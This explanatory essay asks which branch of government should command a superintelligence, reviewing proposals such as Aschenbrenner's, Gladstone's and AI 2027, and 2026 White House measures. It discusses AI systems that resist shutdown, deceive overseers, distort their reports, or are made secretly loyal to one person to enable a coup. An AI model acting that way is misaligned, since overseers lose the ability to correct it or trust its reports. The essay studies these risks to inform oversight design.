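# Which branch of government should command a superintelligence?

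## What it means for a state to command a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field of thought and action. None exists. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls superintelligence hypothetical but says its arrival would transform geopolitics. (President Trump's September 2026 order that US agencies write "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, described in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, uses the term more broadly, covering even simple chatbots.) Several writers have proposed that a national government should build such a system or direct the firms that do. But a government is made up of offices that often compete, including a president or prime minister, armed forces, a legislature, agencies and, in some countries,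 a ruling party, and one of them would have to give the orders.

People disagree about how soon a state might have to command a superintelligence, and the dispute sharpened in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks with internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Partly on this evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that, barring a deliberate slowdown, there would be an AI in 2027 that a company would rather keep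 than a team of the world's best human researchers. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving"; Common Dreams contrasted his view with that of the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of its coming at all. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the date. He argues from in-house data at OpenAI and Google that AI manages far shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts assume, and that the gap is widening. The question of command would be the same in 2027 or 2040, but a state facing it in 2027 would have to rely on the institutions that already exist.

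### The assumption of obedience

Asking which branch should command a superintelligence assumes that it would take orders, and nobody has shown that it would. OpenAI's leaders conceded in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match those its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also wrote that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors that its models could "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information", according to Reuters reporting cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Prospectuses routinely list remote dangers, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely such behavior is, but it does show that the company will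 not promise that its models will obey.

If a superintelligence didn't obey at all, no branch could command it, and the choice of branch wouldn't matter. If it obeyed only in part, the choice would still matter. The system might carry out most orders but distort its reports, so that the commander believed they still had control after losing it. It might also secretly answer to its developer, or to a thief with the right credentials. To guard against such failures, a country would want several bodies able to inspect the system separately, even if that made command less efficient. Assuming obedience therefore makes the case for a single, fast commander look stronger than it is.

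The assumption is still worth making, because a machine that reliably does what it is told is only as safe as the person who commands it.

### What command is not

Command is the authority to give a system orders that it will carry out. Ownership does not guarantee it. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel but took no board seat, according to CoinGape, and it cannot instruct Intel's engineers. Funding gives even less control, since a funder can stop the next payment but cannot recall work already done. Regulators largely permit or prohibit things. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the law that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November 2026 would let regulators block the training or release of a model that lacked adequate safeguards. Such a regulator could keep a model off the market but could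 not order it to break a foreign cipher.

Oversight is the power closest to command and the one people most often confuse with it. It is the power to learn what a commander and a system are doing, and to stop, correct or punish it. An overseer who can stop an operation has a great deal of power, but can use it only after finding out about the operation.

Suppose a private company owns a superintelligence. The legislature pays for its computers and questions its users in committee, a licensing agency decides when the company may train a successor, and the defense ministry gives the system its orders. One night the ministry orders it to break into the telephones of opposition politicians. The company can go to court in the morning, the legislature can hold a hearing and cut next year's money, and the agency can refuse the next license, but the ministry will already have read the messages.

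Real arrangements are less clear than this. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, after Amazon Web Services reportedly alerted officials to a way around its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision among themselves, and it is still unclear who had the authority to make it.

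### Three routes to command

The most straightforward route is nationalization, in which the state takes over the companies or their key assets, namely the data centers, the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ackerman (2026) calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security. A takeover would also raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that, according to The Cairo Review, would be difficult to resolve quickly. But these obstacles matter less as alarm grows, and a government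 that believed a rival was months from a decisive weapon would probably get past them. The law that transferred the assets would still have to specify which office gives the orders.

In a joint venture, the companies continue to exist and share control with the state. During the First World War, the War Industries Board brought officials and businessmen together to direct American production, and a similar committee could run the leading laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal for a government-led project allowed for similar arrangements. The founding contract matters more than how the shares are divided, because it has to settle whose instructions the system follows when the partners disagree.

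Soft nationalization gives the state control gradually, through contracts, security rules, board seats and legal orders, and need not involve a change of ownership. The available levers fall into thirteen groups. The last column of the table shows the most control each group would give the state under the definitions above.

| Levers | Examples, roughly from mild to severe | What the state gains |
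|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | live data on operations, inspections, resident officials | knowledge |
| Management | advisers, a joint committee, board seats, approval of executives | a share in command |
| Joint projects | contracts, shared research, models for the military, a merger of laboratories into one agency | command of a project, or of everything |
| Limits on development | reports, approval of large training runs, licenses, bans | a veto |
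| Limits on customers | disclosure, identity checks, blacklists, the state as sole distributor | a veto, then control of access |
| Limits on use | reports, licenses or bans for particular uses | a veto |
| Computing power | chip registers, export controls, caps, central allocation, public ownership | a veto, then physical control |
| Staff | security clearances, non-compete rules, travel limits, state employment | a say over who does the work |
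| Research | classification, export controls, compulsory sharing, public ownership of inventions | knowledge and secrecy |
| Cybersecurity | incident reports, compulsory precautions, outside audits | knowledge and protection from theft |
| Containment | isolated test systems, human sign-off, an off switch in official hands | the power to stop |
| Shares | a minority stake, a "golden share" with a veto, a majority, a full buyout | ownership, sometimes command |
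| Profits and taxes | limits on profit shifting, a windfall tax, capped returns | money |

Most of these levers give the state knowledge or a veto. Only a few give it command, and these are spread across the state. A defense department signs the contracts, a commerce department administers export controls, and a legislature writes the taxes. The Cairo Review expects the United States to escalate in stages, from compulsory reporting to conditions on release, and then to classified development and government priority over computing power, with seizure reserved for a crisis. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI at the human level across the board) describes a quieter route, in which a couple of officials visit each laboratory and ask, off the record, to follow its progress, without involving Congress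 or the president. The officials could answer to any of several branches, since many have a legitimate claim to jurisdiction. Command could then fall to whichever body approached the laboratories first, without a vote or a public decision.

### Why the branch matters more than usual

Ordinary weapons and agencies need people to operate them. A leader who wants opponents watched or a protest broken up needs someone to draft the order, and technicians, police officers, drivers and payroll clerks to help carry it out. Any of these people can refuse, though more often they delay, ask for the instruction in writing, or call a journalist. No constitution lists them among its checks and balances, but the formal checks depend on them, because a court ruling restrains a minister only if officials obey the court rather than the minister.

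An obedient AI workforce may remove most of the obstacles between an order and its execution. If copies of one system do the drafting, searching and paying, they may all have singular loyalty, meaning that they obey one person or office rather than the law. Laboratories that automated their research would lose a similar obstacle, because few employees would be left to revolt. The Cairo Review lists an employee revolt against defense work among the things that could frustrate a government, and predicts that officials would use legal powers to get around it.

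A superintelligence also has far more uses than any weapon. It could draft a budget, win a lawsuit or write a separate letter to every undecided voter, none of which a nuclear arsenal can do. The branch in command of it would have an advantage in every dispute with the other branches, including any dispute over whether that branch should stay in command. Giving command to the wrong branch would therefore be harder to correct than putting a food inspectorate in the wrong department, which doesn't help the department resist the legislature.

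Reluctant officials are an unreliable check on a government. They have carried out many terrible orders, and they have also obstructed the lawful plans of elected governments. A state with a superintelligence would still need some people at first, since data centers need electricians and guards. But it would clearly come to need fewer, and plans for slowing AI down face the same problem. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that state control could reduce the number of projects in which something might go wrong, but could also put the remaining ones in dangerous human hands.

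### Five tests for a commander

The usual argument for a single executive is speed, since a commander may have to decide before the chance to act has passed. Amodei thinks American frontier laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker reports. Legislatures move more slowly. Eleven weeks after his first call for oversight, in September 2026, there were no new laws, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) observed. But many orders to a superintelligence, such as which disease to study next, would not be urgent, so an office's speed should be judged against what each kind of order requires.

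Whether a commander can be removed depends on both law and technology. The law determines who can dismiss the commander, on what grounds, and how quickly. But an obedient system obeys whoever is on its list of authorized persons, so a president who was convicted in an impeachment trial but kept the credentials would still command the system after losing the legal authority to do so. Someone who is not on the list should therefore control it.

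Nobody can remove a commander for conduct that nobody else has discovered, so access to independent information needs its own test. Outsiders must be able to learn what is happening from sources that neither the commander nor the system controls. They start at a disadvantage because, as Segal observes, the leading laboratories already understand their technology better than the regulators do. METR's visit to Anthropic was unusually deep, but readers of the published version must still take much of its judgement on trust. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurements of the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming less reliable. An overseer who had to rely on the superintelligence's own account of its actions would be in a worse position than any of these.

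We can measure the ability of others to refuse by counting the parties whose agreement or labor an order needs before it takes effect. These might include a second official with a second key, a judge, or the engineers who keep the system running. They might also include the system itself, if its designers made it a law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders no matter who gives them. Such refusal is compatible with obedience, because an office has authority only within its lawful powers. But each added party that can refuse slows the process, so a commander who scores well on this criterion will tend to score worse on speed.

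Reversibility is whether a country could undo the arrangement if it proved to be a bad choice. A statute with an expiry date is easier to undo than a constitutional amendment, but the legal form may matter less than how much the government has come to depend on the superintelligence. A ministry that has dismissed its own analysts cannot resume their work within a week. In the extreme case, which *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* warns about, a malign actor seizes one of the few such systems and centralizes power so thoroughly that nobody can dislodge it. Reversibility deserves the most weight while the answers to the other four tests remain guesswork, because a country that can still change the arrangement can recover from a wrong guess.

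## Plans for an American superintelligence project, 2024 and 2025

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence before June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that spring, brought the idea to a wider public. In "IV. The Project," a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not need to seize the laboratories and might instead contract with them, much as the Defense Department does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He offered this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought it was the only sane option.

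Aschenbrenner argues that company heads should not command a superintelligence because it would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in existence, and democratic societies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. He considers private control the radical proposal, since it bets on an unelected executive becoming a benevolent dictator. He argues that the executive could plausibly overthrow the US government, and would not need the employees' help because AI would by then be doing most of their work. He also does not think that rival companies would keep power in check, since the United States does not restrain its government's use of nuclear weapons by letting many firms keep their own arsenals.

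In his view, the government is restrained by institutions that have lasted for centuries, including the constitution, the courts, and norms such as generals' readiness to refuse illegal orders. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted inherited institutions over newly designed ones. He adds that the laboratories' own special arrangements failed the first time they were tested. He was presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

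He writes very little about which part of the government should give the orders. A footnote suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project. He admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into working out the checks and balances or a sane chain of command. Senate confirmation would be a modest check, because senators would vote on each official only once, probably before the system was finished, and the official would then take orders from the president.

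Aschenbrenner describes the kind of decision a commander would face. Tests of a model's alignment look ambiguous, and the next generation might go wrong, so someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead. He uses this case to argue that ordinary regulation would be too slow. But a decision about a three-month delay could wait a few days for a committee to meet, so even his example does not require a single commander.

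### How the forecast has fared

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to start asking, around 2026 or 2027, whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AI. By the end of November 2026, part of his forecast had come true. Writers such as Ackerman were openly calling for nationalization, and President Trump had said, according to CoinGape, that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The national security agencies had also become involved, most visibly when the government restricted access to Fable 5.

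Other parts of his forecast had not happened. He foresaw a consensus among scientists, executives and officials that superintelligence was close, but Naam's dispute with the forecasters he criticizes shows that there is none. The laboratories had not merged, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Congress had not passed a law in response to Amodei's call for oversight, let alone appropriated trillions of dollars. His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so the lack of a merger does not yet refute it. His complaint about the chain of command has held up best, as the confusion over Fable 5 showed.

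### The Commission and the Gladstone report

In formal advice to Congress in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The quoted phrase doesn't say who would command the program, but the comparison implies military command under the president, since an Army general ran the original project under the president's authority.

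The firm Gladstone AI published a much fuller study in April 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), based on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and builders of data centers. Most of its 62 pages deal with theft, sabotage and loss of control, and only five with the chain of command. Harris and Harris start from the premise that a project could solve every other problem and still fail, because a few people would control the result and might use it for their own ends.

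One of those people could be an obscure political appointee with a four-year term. By overseeing the project, they warn, the appointee might end up with more power than any leader in history, although nobody had chosen the appointee for that. Whoever had the most direct access to the system could use it to deceive or persuade superiors, so the formal chain of command might survive while subordinates made the real decisions. Aschenbrenner's remedy would help little, because senators would have judged the nominee for a much smaller job.

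Harris and Harris want the checks in place before anyone needs them, but they expect this to be hard because checks take time to build and slow the work down, and because secrecy requires that few people know about major decisions. Their model is nuclear weapons, where commanders already have to balance security, response time and democratic accountability. They report that the nuclear chain of command does not always begin with the president. In some circumstances, base commanders or similar officers have delegated authority to launch, subject to further checks, so that they can respond in time. A superintelligence project could likewise let cyber operators make certain urgent decisions within narrow limits and send the rest to someone more accountable to voters.

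The nuclear comparison fails because, as Harris and Harris point out, the operator of a nuclear weapon chooses roughly where to aim and whether to launch, while an instruction to an AI can ask for anything. Narrow delegation requires telling a small order from a large one. An instruction to "secure the government's networks" sounds like routine maintenance, but a superintelligence might carry it out by reading every official's mail.

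They leave the most important details as open questions. They do not settle how many people should have to approve a major decision independently, which decisions count as major, or who should test the members of the chain for signs of duress or foreign influence. They also leave open what would replace the codes and keys of the nuclear system, and how the project could remove a compromised leader by a procedure that nobody could compromise. One of their few concrete rules is that no team member should question the AI alone once it becomes persuasive enough. They also want the overseers to speak to the researchers directly.

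After speaking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, Harris and Harris concluded that if one department had to oversee the project, it would probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nonproliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the department could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have companies build the system in a public-private partnership, and limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. Company staff would then give the system most of its instructions, and the department would know only what its monitors detected.

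The funding plan would also weaken Congress. Investors would pay for much of the work in return for a share of the profits, and the government would contribute "no-year" money, which does not lapse when the fiscal year ends. Harris and Harris want no-year money so that budget disputes cannot halt the project, but they concede that Congress gives up some power when it grants such money. They also want the project to answer to elected representatives, yet their plan would take away one of the few means those representatives have of controlling it.

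Most of their interviewees are anonymous, and they have blacked out passages. When several insiders separately call a chief executive untrustworthy, that is good evidence that colleagues distrust him. Anonymous testimony is much weaker evidence for the claim that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, which outsiders cannot check.

### A board that can stop the work

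Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most developed legal design. She assumes that the government has already centralized AGI development, takes no position on whether it should, and asks how to make the project safer. Her plan centers on a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers from an act of Congress. The project's technical teams would have to show the board, with evidence, that each step was safe: before training began, after its first stage, before anyone used the model internally, and whenever someone proposed giving the model access to more data, computers or other systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

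Stopping would be much easier than continuing. Even junior technical staff could halt a training run at once, although a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board. The president could also order a halt alone. Because the data centers would have no connection to outside networks, the president would have to rely on one designated person inside the project to carry out the order.

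The closest models for Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board are two nuclear agencies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must answer its recommendations but may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for civilian reactors, and she wants her board to have similar authority. Qualified members would be hard to find. A distinguished record in machine learning would not be enough, because most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

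The board's authority would be limited, as far as possible, to technical safety. The wider policy establishment and a "Geopolitics Division" within the project would decide how to use the AI strategically. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that safety and strategy are hard to separate, since fear of a rival can make a risky training run look acceptable. She leaves the concentration of power outside her scope but urges others to take it seriously. The board would therefore have a strong veto over building the system but almost no power to block its use. If a president ordered a finished and technically safe superintelligence to read opposition politicians' messages, the board would have no clear grounds to object.

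### The committee in "AI 2027"

The most detailed account of people giving orders to a finished system is fictional. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario about an imaginary company called OpenBrain. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that the company's best AI may be deceiving it. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company managers. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but gives up after intense protests from employees.

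In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, the Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and brings the rivals' leaders into the project. The enlarged Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

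The Committee's rules are meant to stop any one member from taking over. Nobody may change the Spec, the document that sets out how the AIs should behave, without sign-off from the full Committee. The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to alter the goals of their successors. Every member, along with staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all conversations with the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly ask for advice on outmaneuvering the others. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that an order with the Committee's formal approval outranks one from any individual leader. If "full" sign-off requires unanimity, one member can block a change in whom the AIs obey. If it requires only a majority, as in the vote to slow down, six members could make that change against the wishes of the other four.

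The scenario also describes how one person might get around such rules. A president could argue that the commander-in-chief should command military AIs directly. If the developers had trained the AIs mainly to follow orders, and only half-heartedly to follow the law, the AIs might obey any order that was not flagrantly illegal. The president, or the company's chief executive, could then order them to build a next generation secretly loyal to one person. That order would probably be legal, so even a law-following AI might carry it out, and its successors could then spread through the government and the army. Nobody involved would need to think of it as a coup. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a president reasoning that nobody voted for the chief executive who controls the AIs, and issuing an executive order "to reassert democratic authority", with a longer-term solution to follow.

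No legislator or judge has a reserved seat on the Committee. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to intervene. In the scenario's 2028 election, the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, and the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow. The election stays mostly fair because the Committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly because its members fear being exposed if they don't. Eventually the Committee must either hand its power to democratic institutions or use it to end democracy, and AI 2027 describes a plausible path to each. Congress has real influence only if the Committee is divided, because the AIs then serve no single faction.

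"AI 2027" is a story, so it cannot show how likely any of this is. It says that it is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that its hopeful ending makes optimistic assumptions about aligning the AI. It is useful here because it describes the procedure in enough detail for a reader to find the weak points. The rules protect the Committee's members from one another much better than they protect everyone else from its power.

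### Old institutions without the people who could refuse

Aschenbrenner's trust in tested institutions conflicts with his own forecast. In Situational Awareness, he argues that a chief executive could overthrow the government because AI would have replaced the employees who might have objected. But AI would replace people in a government project too. He expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s, and billions of superintelligent agents to run the economy and the military. By then, the generals he counts on to refuse would have few soldiers whose cooperation mattered.

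Harris and Harris, who also want the country to prepare for a national project, take the opposite view of the constitution. They write that its mechanisms have lasted, but that nobody built them for power on this scale, and that the checks and balances on which American democracy depends "simply fall apart" when faced with superintelligence. That may be too sweeping, because judges would still rule and people would still vote, even if fewer officials were left to carry out rulings.

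The Burkean argument might still hold as a relative claim, since even weakened courts and elections may restrain a president better than a board of directors restrains a chief executive. But a chief executive who misuses a superintelligence still faces a government with its own police and soldiers, and perhaps its own AI. If the government has the only superintelligence, no comparable power exists inside the country to resist it.

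In AI 2027, OpenBrain's employees can save their chief executive in October 2027 because the company still depends on them, and the government acts only because an insider talked to a newspaper. A year later, only refusals by members of the Committee matter. If a real project followed a similar course, the old institutions would work well early on and badly later, so Congress and the courts would have to secure their position while the project still depended on human workers.

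Designers could try to make the AI refuse orders that people would have refused. AI 2027 suggests training AIs to follow the rule of law, testing military systems to make sure they would not assist a coup, and having them stay out of constitutional crises that are truly ambiguous. This could work better than relying on generals, since some generals obey illegal orders. But thousands of officers each decide for themselves, and a president would need years to replace them all and would attract attention by trying. Copies of one AI share the same training, and whoever controls the training can change all of them at once. The rule about who may alter the training would then have to provide the protection that the officers' independence provides now. Such a rule would be new, so the centuries of experience that Burke's followers appeal to would give little guidance about whether it would hold.

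### The case against any national project

Some critics reject a national project regardless of who would command it. Thierer objects that every technological revolution brings calls for central management. The doubts that Harris and Harris heard about the government's ability to run such a project support his objection. They propose leaving daily operations with the companies, which deals with the problem of competence but also returns much of the practical control to the executives whom Aschenbrenner wanted to displace.

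Another objection is that an American project would give rival countries reason to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state's bid for dominance through AI threatens its rivals, because if the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can threaten their survival. Rivals could respond with anything from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centers. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in it.

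Harris and Harris accept that a project would provoke sabotage. They write that a superintelligence cluster would use too much energy to be hidden, so China would know about it from the start. But they expect private companies doing the same work to face the same attacks and be less able to withstand them. This reply is fair, but they also want American agencies to disrupt Chinese projects from the first day, which would give China a further reason to strike back.

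The threat of sabotage also affects the choice of commander. A government that expects an attack on its project at any moment has good reason to keep the project's leadership small and let it act fast, which favors the executive over a legislature or a board. If mutual threats discouraged every country from racing to build superintelligence, governments would have more time to deliberate and less need for a single decision-maker. The outcome depends on how easily rivals can see and damage one another's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy. In AI 2027, tighter security leaves the United States and China deadlocked in cyberspace, and China considers going to war.

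Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call a race of this kind a "Manhattan Trap". Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses, haste makes a loss of control more likely, and a government that wins could undermine liberal democracy at home. They conclude that the United States and China would both do better to hold back if each could be confident that the other was doing the same.

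Supporters of a project say this confidence is missing. None of the national security professionals Harris and Harris consulted took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously, and the two estimate that the technology to verify an agreement without trust is years away. Hastings-Woodhouse draws a more useful conclusion, that a separate team, perhaps in one of the Energy Department's laboratories, should develop ways to verify a treaty so that the United States could still change course if AGI proved too dangerous to build.

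Distrust of China does not resolve the worry about democracy at home. Harris and Harris reply to that worry that Xi Jinping alone would in practice control a superintelligence under the Communist Party, while an American project could at least have checks. The comparison favors the American project if those are the only two possibilities and the checks are real, but their report leaves most of the checks to be designed.

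Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that no country can win the race to build a superintelligence because nobody knows how to control one. If he is right, the most important power over a project is the power to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse sees an advantage for a central project here, because its leaders could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful domestic competitor would ignore it. Foreign competitors would remain, however, and leaders would still be tempted to continue. Many of the laboratory insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed did not expect their leaders to act on signs of deception by an AI, especially under extreme pressure to release new capabilities. Government managers racing China would also be under pressure, which is a reason to give the power to halt to people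 whose careers do not depend on finishing first.

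## The president as commander: the White House arrangements of 2026

Most plans for an American superintelligence project leave the president at the top of the chain of command, if only because they name nobody else. In 2026 the White House made its own arrangements for advanced AI. No superintelligence exists yet, so none of these arrangements gives President Trump command of one, but they show which officials a president turns to when AI becomes urgent and whom those officials answer to.

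### A voluntary review of new models

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House had been ready to issue a nearly identical order in late May but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The final order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian networks 60 days to design a review of new models. Classified tests would measure how well a model can hack, and the director of the NSA would decide whether it was capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*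 (2026).

The review is voluntary for developers. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section on new models authorizes compulsory licensing or permits. The review therefore gives the state a month's knowledge of a model, and only of its hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at persuading senators would not qualify.

Outsiders learn even less. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, more than five weeks after the deadline for designing it. The temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 suggests that officials can put more pressure on a company than a voluntary review implies.

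### The Accord and the new label

On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch and signed two documents. One was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

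Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. The companies choose their own auditors because the Accord creates no common government-appointed one, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The president receives no reports under these terms. The Accord is incomplete as a constitution because it leaves open who in the government may give orders to an AI system and who may stop them.

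The other document ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and Hindustan Times printed it in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now the new term keeps the old legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress, because he can change the term his departments use but needs legislators to change the statutes. If Congress adopted the new term without narrowing the definition, a law that put "Super Intelligence" under the president's direction would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

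### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Despite its name, it is a committee that coordinates federal policy on AI. It commands no superintelligence, and press accounts of its charter mention no power to give orders to any other AI system.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and so is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay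 Clayton*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Senate does not vote on a chief of staff, and the Force's reported members include no legislators or judges. The Force also has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so Trump or any successor could abolish it immediately. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

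The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started the 120 days it has to report, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so its report is due by about 12 February 2027. The members discussed no new laws or rules. They asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks leads, to study AI's risks, and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks.

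Two days later Clayton said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", as MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was considering requiring incident reports, and cited Anthropic test agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems. Unlike a police officer, Clayton's Force has no statute to back such an instruction, although several of its members run agencies that do have legal powers.

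The heads of intelligence, defense and the Treasury already belong to the Force and answer to the president through it, so it would be a natural place from which to direct a superintelligence if one appeared soon.

### The case for a single commander

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic defense of a single executive in *Federalist* No. 70, a 1788 newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Some Americans wanted several executives, or one who needed the consent of a council. Hamilton replied that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any group. He also thought one executive was safer than several, because the public can watch one person closely, while the members of a group can blame one another when something goes wrong.

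Hamilton's argument that a single executive can act quickly fits some orders to a superintelligence very well. If the system detected an attack on the power grid at night, aides could wake the president much faster than anyone could assemble 535 legislators. The events of 2026 also give the argument some support. Trump named the leaders of the Force five days after his lunch with the executives, when Congress had still passed no law. But he then gave the Force four months to write a report, so having one person in charge did not make every step quick.

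Unity has been harder to achieve. Three departments share the review of new models, and the Force has a chair and three vice chairs. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters. Novak mocked it in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. If a laboratory concealed a serious breach, at least half a dozen officials could reasonably say that someone else was responsible. Hamilton disliked executive councils for this reason. His defenders can answer that the president is still responsible for all these officials, and that a real system of command could be far simpler than a collection of policy committees.

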